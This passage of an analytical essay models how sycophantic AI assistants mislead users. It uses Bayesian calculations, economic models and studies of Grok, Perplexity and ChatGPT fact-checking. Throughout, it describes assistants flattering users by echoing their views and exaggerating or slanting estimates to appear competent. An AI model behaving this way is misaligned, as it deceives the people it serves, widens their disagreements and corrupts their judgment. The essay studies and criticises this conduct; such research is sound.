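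Participants in the confirming group saw only true examples, like Chandra and colleagues' users whose assistant reports only true evidence. A participant who knew that the agent was choosing sequences to fit their guess should have gained no confidence from them. The sequence 8-10-12 would then show only that some sequence satisfies both the guess and the rule, which 2-4-6 had already shown. When someone asks an assistant to list the signs that a photo is AI-made, the list is likewise weak evidence if the assistant would have produced a similar one for a genuine photo.

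### How ideal are these Bayesians?

The naive users in both models are rational in the sense used here, but they rule out from the start that the assistant is sycophantic, so they cannot become suspicious however often it agrees with them. The finding that half of them spiral is therefore about people who hold a false belief about their source that no evidence can change. Only the informed user's case tests whether sycophancy can mislead an ideal Bayesian, and probability theory limits how much it can mislead that user.

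Suppose the informed user starts at 0.50. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy that the user thinks possible, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99. The argument has four steps:

1. A credence of 99% is odds of 99. Since the user starts at even odds, they reach it only if the conversation so far is at least 99 times as probable if the false claim were true as it is given that the claim is false.
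2. Consider every possible conversation up to the moment when the user first reaches 99%. Each of them is at most 1/99 as probable in the actual world as in an imaginary world where the claim is true.
3. Only one of these conversations can happen, because a user can reach 99% for the first time only once. In the imaginary world, their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.
4. In the actual world, they add up to at most 1/99, or about 1%.

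The user's own messages don't affect this. They depend only on the user's credence at the time, so they are equally probable in both worlds given the earlier conversation.

Statisticians know the general result well. Pawel (2024), in *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, calls it the universal bound on misleading evidence, and Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a similarly short proof. The bound holds even for someone who checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it looks convincing. A user who keeps asking until the assistant has persuaded them therefore has the same protection as one who decides in advance to ask ten questions.

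The bound depends on the user's starting credence and the credence at which they act. A user who starts 90% sure of the false claim needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 11 to reach 99%, so the bound rises to 1 in 11. For a user who starts at 50% but acts at 95%, it is 1 in 19.

The bound limits only the average across levels of sycophancy, so it can also fail at a particular level. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same point about trials that compare two versions of a product: an error rate that is low on average can be higher for certain effect sizes, especially small ones. When assistants could invent evidence, very high sycophancy rarely misled informed users, so the rate could still exceed 1% at moderate levels, where Chandra and colleagues found the most spirals.

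The spiral rate at a single level can exceed the average by more if the user thinks that level is unlikely. If the user gives a level a probability of *w*, the spiral rate there can be at most 1/(99*w*). If the user considers eleven levels equally likely, the limit at each is 11/99, or about 11%. As *w* approaches zero, the limit disappears. The naive user is the extreme case, giving the assistant's actual level a probability of zero. Pawel notes that the bound is invalid when the model of the data is wrong.

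A user can know that an assistant is sycophantic and still have the wrong model of it. The informed user in the simulations assumes that the assistant's rate of sycophancy is constant, which is true there but may not be true of real assistants. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises an extension by Gallacher in which the assistant becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, and spirals develop faster. An informed user who assumed a constant rate would not be guaranteed protection from such an assistant. The paper also points out that the user in these models talks only to a chatbot, and proposes a model in which people also talk to their neighbours.

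Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies can bring the risk close to that of an impartial assistant, but reply that small increases are still dangerous at scale. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." The point about scale is sound, but we can't use the simulated rates to estimate how many people are at risk. An impartial assistant also misleads 0.8% of users in this model, because the evidence is sometimes misleading by chance. Only the excess over that figure is due to sycophancy, and it depends on settings that the researchers chose for convenience.

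The right level of sycophancy for the model is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for leading assistants, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, but the assistant abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In the model, a sycophantic reply disregards the truth entirely, so a rate that includes other kinds of agreement may be too high. For naive users whose assistant can invent evidence, a rate of 58.2% puts the tipping point at a credence of 0.43 in the truth, and one misleading reply is enough to take them past it. At 14.7%, there is no tipping point.

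## How do sycophancy and differing trust work together?

When two users disagree, a sycophantic assistant can mislead them in opposite directions. How far it moves each user depends on how much that user trusts it, and its answers also change that trust.

In the central example, the believer gives a clip a 0.80 chance of being real and the sceptic gives it 0.20. Both have a trust of 0.6 in the assistant, and a randomizer would say "real" half the time. An honest assistant gives both users the same verdict, here "real". A fully sycophantic one says "real" to the believer and "not real" to the sceptic. We calculated the results with the Bovens and Hartmann model, assuming that both users are naive.

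| | Believer's credence | Sceptic's credence | Belief gap | Believer's trust | Sceptic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Honest assistant | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Sycophantic assistant | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As before, the honest assistant brings the users' beliefs closer together but makes their trust in it diverge. The sycophantic assistant drives their beliefs apart, and both users trust it more afterwards. It gained that trust by telling them opposite things, so widespread trust in an assistant doesn't show that its users agree. A survey of these two people would also rank the sycophantic assistant above the honest one, which lowers their average trust to 0.54.

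This is belief polarization, but the users read different verdicts rather than the same evidence. It can therefore happen with a single assistant, even if neither user expects it to be wrong. These users started with the same trust in the assistant and view of how it works, and disagreed only about the clip. They would discover the contradiction if they compared their chats, but nothing in a private conversation prompts them to.

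### Partial sycophancy

Real assistants echo their users only some of the time. Suppose an assistant echoes each user in a fixed share of its answers and is right in 80% of the rest. The table shows the results we calculated, averaged over all the answers the two users might get. The informed users know how often the assistant echoes them.

| Share of echoed answers | Belief gap, naive users | Belief gap, informed users | Average trust, naive users |
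|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

If the assistant echoes naive users more than about 36% of the time, they end up further apart, on average, than they started. At worst, informed users learn nothing from the assistant and disagree as much as they did before.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also models two users with different priors, who can correct for the slant they expect. They converge less if the AI is more sycophantic than they expect. In our example, sycophancy weakens convergence even among users who know exactly how sycophantic the AI is, because answers that echo the user's view carry no information.

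### Five pairs of users

The next table covers cases where the assistant agrees with each user but the users have different beliefs about the assistant. An informed user thinks half of the assistant's answers simply echo the user. The trusting believer starts with a trust of 0.9 and the distrustful sceptic with 0.1, while everyone else starts with 0.6. The last sceptic expects a slant towards "real" and thinks an unreliable assistant would say "real" 90% of the time. For comparison, the final column shows the belief gap if the assistant had told both users "real".

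| Believer and sceptic | Credences | Belief gap | Trust | Belief gap if both read "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Both informed | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Naive believer, informed sceptic | 0.94 and 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.71 and 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Trusting believer, distrustful sceptic | 0.99 and 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.94 and 0.15 | 0.75 |
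| Naive believer, sceptic who expects a slant | 0.94 and 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.71 and 0.92 | 0.54 |

The belief gap starts at 0.60 in every row and grows. The trust gap stays at zero in the first two rows, and grows to 0.06 in the third and 0.22 in the last. For the trusting believer and the distrustful sceptic, the trust gap shrinks slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78.

For the informed pair, agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, as in the previous section. The believer's odds rise from 4 to 6, a credence of 0.86, and the sceptic moves equally far the other way. Their trust barely changes, because they expect agreement with a probability of 0.90 from a reliable assistant and 0.75 from a randomizer. The gap grows to 0.71 here because the assistant agrees with both of them. On other occasions it would contradict one of them, which brings their average gap down to 0.54.

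Different levels of trust can widen the gap even without sycophancy. When the trusting believer and the distrustful sceptic both read the verdict "real", the believer moves from 0.80 to 0.99 and the sceptic only from 0.20 to 0.23. Both credences rise, so this isn't polarization in the strict sense, but the gap grows to 0.75. Sycophancy widens it only a little more, to 0.82.

The gap is widest for the pair in which the sceptic expects the assistant to be slanted against them. This sceptic treats "not real" as an admission from the other side and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 + 0.6/(0.4 × 0.1) = 16 in favour of "fake", compared with 4 for a naive user. People who suspect an assistant of political bias against them may therefore be especially easy to flatter if they suspect the wrong kind of bias.

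### Distrust blocks corrections too

Suppose the clip is real, and the sceptic starts with a credence of 0.20 that it is. An assistant misleads the sceptic if it agrees with them and corrects them if it says "real".

| The sceptic's view of the assistant | Credence after agreement | Credence after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, trust of 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Naive, trust of 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
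| Naive, trust of 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Trust of 0.6, thinks half of all answers are echoes | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Trust of 0.6, expects a slant towards "real" | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A sceptic with a trust of 0.1 loses only three percentage points to flattery, but also gains only three from a correction. General distrust prevents most of the harm from flattery and most of the benefit from corrections.

The informed sceptic does much better, losing six points to flattery and gaining 30 from a correction, because they discount only the assistant's agreement and give its disagreement full weight. It is therefore better to be wary of an assistant's agreement than of everything it says. But this helps only if the assistant sometimes disagrees. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, informed users learned little from a heavily sycophantic assistant.

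A sceptic who expects the assistant to be slanted against their views discounts its corrections and accepts its flattery too readily. The assistant's actual fault is that it tends to agree with them, so they have more reason to be wary when it agrees than when it corrects them.

### Why agreement can look like competence

A company might make its assistant sycophantic because people enjoy agreement, but also because agreement can make the assistant seem more reliable. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes this second motive in news organisations. A Bayesian reader who is unsure how good a source is will think better of it when its reports match what the reader expected. Firms that want a reputation for quality then slant their reports towards their customers' prior beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off.

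Our own example shows why a match between an assistant's verdicts and the user's expectations is evidence of quality. Suppose a user correctly expects 80 out of 100 clips to be real. A perfect assistant would flag the 20 fakes. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would flag 18 of the fakes and, by mistake, 8 of the real clips, for a total of 26. The weaker assistant flags more clips, so each "real" verdict is slight evidence that the user has the better one. The weaker assistant could match the perfect one's total by withholding six flags, but if it chose them at random, about four of the six would have been correct.

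The opposite slant would impress a user who expected 80 fakes. A newspaper that prints one edition can lean towards only one of these readers, but an assistant can lean towards each in a separate conversation. An incentive to look competent could therefore produce the sycophantic assistant in the first table.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, but such evidence is often missing for authenticity verdicts. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias.

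### When looking competent requires exaggeration

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, agreeing with the reader makes a report look competent because it can give only one of two answers, and the reader expects one more than the other. Cheng and Reshidi show that the incentive to agree reverses when the answer is an estimate on a continuous scale, such as how many people attended a rally shown in a video.

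In the model, the user and the AI start with the same estimate, which represents what the user already thinks and has told the AI. The AI then gets its own evidence. An honest AI gives better evidence more weight, so its answers tend to fall further from the user's starting estimate. The company advertises a level of precision, but the AI may be less precise on the user's topic, and the user doesn't know whether it is. The company chooses in advance, for instance through training, a rule for turning a less precise AI's estimates into answers. The user knows the rule, reads the answer, and may check it against the truth. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the AI is as precise as advertised, and the model includes no reward for agreeing with the user.

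A precise AI gives bolder answers because it relies less on what the user already thought. A weaker AI therefore looks better if it exaggerates. When users check every answer with the same probability, Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company's best rule is to multiply each departure from the user's estimate by a fixed factor greater than 1. With no checks at all, the factor is

$$k_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_H}{\beta_L}}$$

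where β is the weight that an honest AI gives its own evidence, from 0 to 1. β_H is that weight at the advertised precision, and β_L is the weight on the user's topic.

Cheng and Reshidi illustrate the model with β_H = 0.97 and β_L = 0.3. With these values, the factor is 1.80 without checks, 1.19 if users check a quarter of the answers, and 1.06 if they check all of them. In our example, a user thinks 10,000 people attended the rally, and the AI's own estimate is 14,000. The AI would answer about 17,200 without checks, 14,800 if users check a quarter of the time, and 14,200 if they always check. Some exaggeration remains even when users always check, because a very small distortion does almost no damage when checked, while the gain in apparent precision is larger.

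Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt a weaker AI even if it answered honestly, because its estimates are usually further from the truth than the advertised precision implies. The company can avoid some checks by making the answers less surprising. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, users never check an answer that matches their own estimate, and they check answers far from it up to a quarter of the time. The company's best rule then moves the answer towards the user's view for about 85% of the AI's estimates and exaggerates the rest. If the advertised precision is high enough, the AI is sycophantic across any given range of estimates where more surprising answers are more likely to be checked.

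Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best choice in this model. However, sycophancy fades as the AI's precision on the topic approaches the advertised level. It also fades when the AI has almost no information about the topic, because nearly all its honest estimates would then be close to the user's, and it would have to spread them out to look precise.

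Cheng and Reshidi show that a Bayesian user should check surprising answers more often only if the stakes rise quickly enough with the surprise. A surprising answer is more likely to come from a precise AI, so a user who only wants an accurate estimate gains less from checking it. The stakes could rise quickly enough for someone who is blamed for an error only when the AI's answer led them to depart from the status quo.

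The theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. In support, Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found that models adopt a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. But models might defer to users more on law because they are less sure of the answer. The paper does not show that any company trains its models for the reason the theory gives.

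An authenticity verdict usually has two possible answers, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's version fits better. A concern for reputation could then favour agreement no matter how users choose which verdicts to check. If assistants gave probabilities instead, the same concern might make them overconfident, since a better assistant's probabilities would tend to be closer to 0 and 1.

### Choosing between two assistants

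The incentives change again when a user compares two answers and picks one source. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models this choice, and its main application is human evaluators comparing chatbots. In the model, the truth is a number between −1 and 1. One source knows it, the other knows nothing, and both want only to be chosen. The user has a rough signal, within a known distance of the truth, and can reject any answer that is further than that from the signal.

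If only one answer is plausible, the user has found the informed source. If both are plausible, the sources are equally credible and the user has to break the tie. If the user does this by tossing a coin, the uninformed source does best by giving answers near the middle of the range, because those are the most likely to seem plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy.

The user can prevent it by favouring the more extreme answer in a tie. "Extreme" here means less likely to seem plausible beforehand, not politically extreme. If the user favours that answer by the right amount, the uninformed source gains nothing by playing safe, and the informed source does best by telling the truth. The user loses nothing, because the tied sources are equally credible. Using Hörner and Onuchic's formula, we calculate that the user picks the informed source 79% of the time if the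 user's signal can be off by up to 0.5. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the two sources would do better.

The incentive to play safe returns if the user breaks ties in the opposite direction, preferring the more comfortable of two plausible answers. It also returns when the user already has a favourite assistant. Suppose the user thinks there is a 75% chance that the favourite is the informed source, and the signal can again be off by up to 0.5. If the favourite is in fact uninformed, it answers only from the middle third of the range, while an uninformed rival would use the whole range. A user's favourite assistant may therefore have the strongest incentive to give safe answers. The model has only one user, but a believer and a sceptic with different favourites could each face this problem.

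### Keeping the assistant that agrees

A naive user can come to prefer a sycophantic assistant to a perfect one without valuing agreement for its own sake. In our example, a user considers ten unrelated clips, is 80% sure of an opinion about each, and is right about eight. The user starts with a trust of 0.6 and assumes that an assistant either is perfect or answers at random, saying "real" half the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is perfect by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each contradiction multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

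A perfect assistant agrees with the user eight times and contradicts them twice, which raises the user's trust in it to 0.91. A fully sycophantic assistant agrees all ten times, which raises the user's trust in it to 0.99. A user who keeps whichever assistant they trust more will therefore keep the sycophantic one.

An informed user would be suspicious of the ten agreements, because a perfect assistant would agree all ten times with a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The two contradictions are evidence that the assistant is perfect, because a fully sycophantic one would never have made them.

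Choosing among assistants can divide people even when none is sycophantic. In the earlier example with two conflicting assistants, the believer came to favour A and the sceptic B. Hearing both assistants' verdicts on a second clip then moved the believer from 0.50 to 0.70 and the sceptic from 0.50 to 0.30. If each had asked only their favourite, they would have moved to 0.77 and 0.23, so the gap would have been 0.53 instead of 0.40. They would also have lost the chance to discover whether the other assistant was more accurate.

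This kind of sorting would show up in usage data because groups with different beliefs would use different assistants. Division through sycophancy would be harder to see because everyone could be using the same assistant and rating it highly.

The evidence on whether people choose sycophantic assistants is mixed. Cheng and Reshidi cite Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people trust and prefer sycophantic models even though those models harm their judgment. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares assistants' benchmark results with users' experiences of them, and likewise suggests that a favourable rating may not mean an assistant is helpful or reliable.

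The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests the opposite. Its 1,510 American participants discussed decisions with a chatbot that had either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want that version again, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

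These effects are small. The experiment did not offer an impartial assistant, and even the ordinary version was sycophantic, so the results show only that people did not want more sycophancy than they usually get. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may already have set sycophancy close to the level users like best. If so, competition for users would tend to keep it there.

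## Do people trust different assistants along political lines?

Two people who trust different assistants can read the same pair of conflicting verdicts on a clip and disagree more about whether it is authentic. If their choice of assistant has nothing to do with politics, these disagreements won't follow party lines. But if Republicans trust one assistant and Democrats another, conflicting verdicts will tend to increase their disagreement about clips they already see differently.

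X is a natural place to look for this pattern because its users can tag either of two rival assistants, Grok or Perplexity, under a post. Perplexity is made by an AI search company of the same name.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the two bots from February to September 2025. An earlier version of the paper had a lower total, which the news site Indicator reported as almost 1.4 million. The requests mostly concerned politics, economics and current events, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. That share was more than twice as high in Bobek and colleagues' sample, so it depends heavily on what counts as a request.

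Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. In a thread about the paper, Rand puts the differences at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. If these figures compare numbers of users, we calculate that about 61% of the partisans who asked Grok were Republicans and about 54% of those who asked Perplexity were Democrats. Both bots therefore had many users from each party. The political make-up of X can't fully explain these differences, since both bots work on X.

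People may ask an assistant about a post without trusting it. Grok is built into X, and some people tag it to mock a poster. A Democrat might also ask Grok about a Republican's post because the Republican would find it harder to dismiss an answer from Elon Musk's assistant.

Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which Rand says were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated Republican posts inaccurate more often. Grok's Republican users favour an assistant that often rates their own side's posts inaccurate, which seems to conflict with the idea that people prefer assistants that agree with them. But the requests don't show what users believed beforehand. A Republican who asks about another Republican's post may already doubt it, and would then take "false" as agreement.

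### How often the two bots contradict each other

Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply. If a Republican asked Grok about one of these posts and a Democrat asked Perplexity, they would get opposite verdicts about one time in seven. The rate for ordinary posts may be lower, because people are probably more likely to consult both bots about a disputed post.

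The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The difference between the bots is too small to rank them on only 100 posts. Both bots look better compared with the 64.0% figure than with 100%, since even professionals often disagree about how to rate a post.

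The versions of Grok available to developers through an API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did. According to Rand, the API version of Grok 4 agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. A user who trusts or distrusts "Grok" is therefore treating several products of different quality as one.

The paper's first version compared the bots with community notes. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that of the posts that community notes had judged misleading, the bots called 21% to 28% true. We can learn little from these comparisons about how well the bots recognise fake videos.

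### What the name adds

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to find out how people respond to the verdicts. Reading an AI fact check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks did in other studies. Their responses split by party when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

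The split appeared when participants learned the assistant's name, so the name seems to have caused it, rather than the content of the fact checks. The response to Perplexity shows that people don't split along party lines over every named assistant. Its users on X lean Democratic, but Republicans in the experiment did not trust it less because of that.

Democrats may also have moved towards Grok's verdicts, but less far than Republicans did, so a split by party is not necessarily belief polarization in the strict sense.

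### Chatbots built to lean left or right

Political leanings mattered much less in two experiments with chatbots that had no well-known name. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Both had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The researchers showed participants examples of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, or Fox News and Breitbart, but did not tell them which way it leaned.

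In total, 705 Americans took part in two experiments. Each rated eight political headlines on a five-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust, discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again. In the first, 412 people used each chatbot for half of the headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight. The table shows how much their trust in the headlines changed on average.

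| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the chatbot's verdicts even when it was politically opposed to them. The clearest exception came in the first experiment. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side, participants' trust rose less if they saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as moderate. There was no such effect for false headlines.

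The chatbots were also persuasive when they were wrong. When a chatbot mistakenly labelled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly labelled it true. Mistakes were fairly rare. The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true.

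This accuracy may explain why the political leanings mattered so little. The chatbots framed their answers differently, but both usually reached the right verdict and backed it with sources, so a Bayesian who noticed this would be right to follow either. The experiments show that people accept good corrections from a chatbot with opposing politics, but they don't show how people respond when a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot contradict each other. Some of the change in ratings may also come from asking people the same question twice, which the experiments can't rule out because no group rated the headlines again without using a chatbot.

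When participants could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. On X, by contrast, Republicans' preference for Grok was stronger than Democrats' preference for Perplexity. The two cases aren't directly comparable, though, because Perplexity doesn't present itself as left-wing. The moderates' choices also suggest that many people simply found the left-leaning chatbot's sources more familiar or respectable.

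### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased against them

Unlike an anonymous chatbot, Grok has had years of publicity about its owner's politics. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the effect of such publicity by giving people a reason to distrust ChatGPT. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, participants discussed that belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds while staying truthful.

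Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the strongest one. The share of participants who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the strongest one.

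Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than dismissing the assistant or losing interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend their side. But a Bayesian could also question a suspect source more closely, so this alone doesn't show that the participants were irrational. How much participants trusted AI in general to provide reliable information made little difference.

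The warning weakened persuasion but did not reverse it. As a rough illustration of our own, suppose a user starts at a credence of 0.50 and would have moved to 0.80 after a verdict. If the warning makes that movement 28% smaller, they end at about 0.72. In Olsson's model, they would then expect the assistant to be right 72% of the time, which is still far from treating its verdicts as evidence for the opposite.

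Politicians and activists have been giving people similar warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention Trump's executive order against "woke AI" and a left-wing campaign called QuitGPT. Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (December 2026) discusses Vice President JD Vance's claim that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. A single short warning has a modest effect, but experiments have not shown what years of such warnings would do.

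### Republicans and AI labels

An AI fact check without a company's name may even have an advantage among Republicans. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans for a simulated social media feed with fictional posts that endorsed real statements by Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or community notes, and others had none.

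Overall, labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best and reliably outperformed labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the human alternatives. The effect is small, though, and the study measured whether people reacted to, reposted or commented on a post, not whether they believed it. Someone could stop reposting a claim but still believe it, or comment on it to disagree.

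These results are more favourable to AI than those of an early experiment with ChatGPT 3.5. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed the model's fact checks to some of their 2,159 American participants. Belief in true headlines that it had wrongly labelled false fell by about 13 percentage points, and overall the fact checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The model labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. But people still followed mistaken verdicts when they came from GPT-5.1.

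### Trust in AI and trust in a company

Surveys show that Republicans and Democrats use AI at similar rates. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February of that year, which found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean towards each party. Use differs much more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and older. But adults under 30 are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, with nearly half holding that view.

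An American Press Institute survey of Americans aged 13 and over also found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in their confidence in AI chatbots as a source of news. By contrast, 22% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans reported confidence in national news organisations. Chatbots had the lowest overall confidence of the four types of source in the survey, behind local news, national news and influencers. Confidence in chatbots is therefore less divided by party than confidence in the national press, but this is partly because few people in either party trust chatbots much.

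Opinions of AI companies are more divided. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in an annual poll of corporate reputations. In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points.

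Polls about AI companies can't show which assistants' verdicts people accept, because a company's reputation is different from the slant people expect from its assistant. OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A Republican might respect OpenAI as a business and still discount what ChatGPT says about a Republican politician.

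An assistant's political reputation can also differ from how people rate its answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a co-author of the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, describes how Americans rated the answers of models released by late summer 2025. They judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing, although Grok has a Republican following on X. Even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left.

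By October 2026, Grok's answers seemed closer to its reputation, at least when it was forced to choose. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study that made two models pick candidates in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the developers' API, and the ordinary apps refused to answer the same question. Forced votes are a poor guide to ordinary fact checks, but a user who hears about such results could reasonably expect the two assistants to slant their answers differently.

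Trends in trust differ by company and country. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over a year. Grok's maker, xAI, lost the most, 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. Outside the English-speaking countries, trust in AI was rising, and trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market Morning Consult tracks. All the evidence in this section about political divisions comes from the United States.

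### How many people does this affect?

Most Americans don't get news from chatbots. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults do, while 44% use ChatGPT for any purpose and 8% use Grok. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports on an August 2025 Pew survey that asked how often people did so. In that survey, 9% said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and another 16% said they did so rarely. Because the two surveys worded their questions differently, we can't tell from these figures whether the habit is growing.

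Of the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew Research Center that distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason. That is about 23% of all adults, by our calculation. Because these people don't use chatbots, they won't ask one whether a clip is real, and surveys of users leave out some of the strongest distrust.

However, *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to fact-check claims. The small share of people who consult Grok about politics may include many who argue about politics online.

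### What the models need and what the data show

In Henderson and Gebharter's model, two conflicting verdicts polarize belief only if people disagree about which assistant is more reliable, not just about AI in general. The makeup of Grok's users on X and people's responses to its name suggest that some Republicans and Democrats disagree in this way. The two bots' contradictory ratings are the conflicting verdicts.

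Political sorting can make polarization more common than the maximum of one quarter of cases in their analysis. In our own example, people choose between assistants as the participants in He and colleagues' second experiment did, and they trust the one they would choose more than the other. An unreliable assistant is equally likely to say "real" or "fake". Conservatives are more inclined than liberals to believe a certain clip, which the right-leaning assistant calls real and the left-leaning one calls fake. If a randomly chosen conservative and a randomly chosen liberal both read both verdicts, the probability that they polarize is 0.642 × 0.888, or 57%.

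But assistants don't contradict each other about every clip. If they did so 13.6% of the time, as Grok and Perplexity did, such a pair of people would polarize on at most about 8% of clips. On the rest, the verdicts would agree or differ less sharply, or the contradiction would bring the two people closer together.

There is much less evidence that a single verdict polarizes people. That would require one person to expect the assistant to be wrong more often than right. On average, people followed the politically opposed chatbots, and ChatGPT still changed minds after the strongest warning. These averages could hide a minority who do the opposite of what an assistant tells them. To find them, researchers would have to ask each person how often they expect the assistant to be right.

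None of these studies measured a person's trust in two assistants and then showed that person conflicting verdicts from them. The surveys also don't ask what people think an unreliable assistant would say, although this can determine which way a conflict moves them. The political differences in trust could come from disagreements over earlier verdicts, as in the example where two users with equal trust came to favour different assistants, or from what people have heard about Elon Musk. Telling these explanations apart would require following people's trust over time, starting before they read their first verdict.

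## Do people respond to verdicts and to flattery as the models assume?

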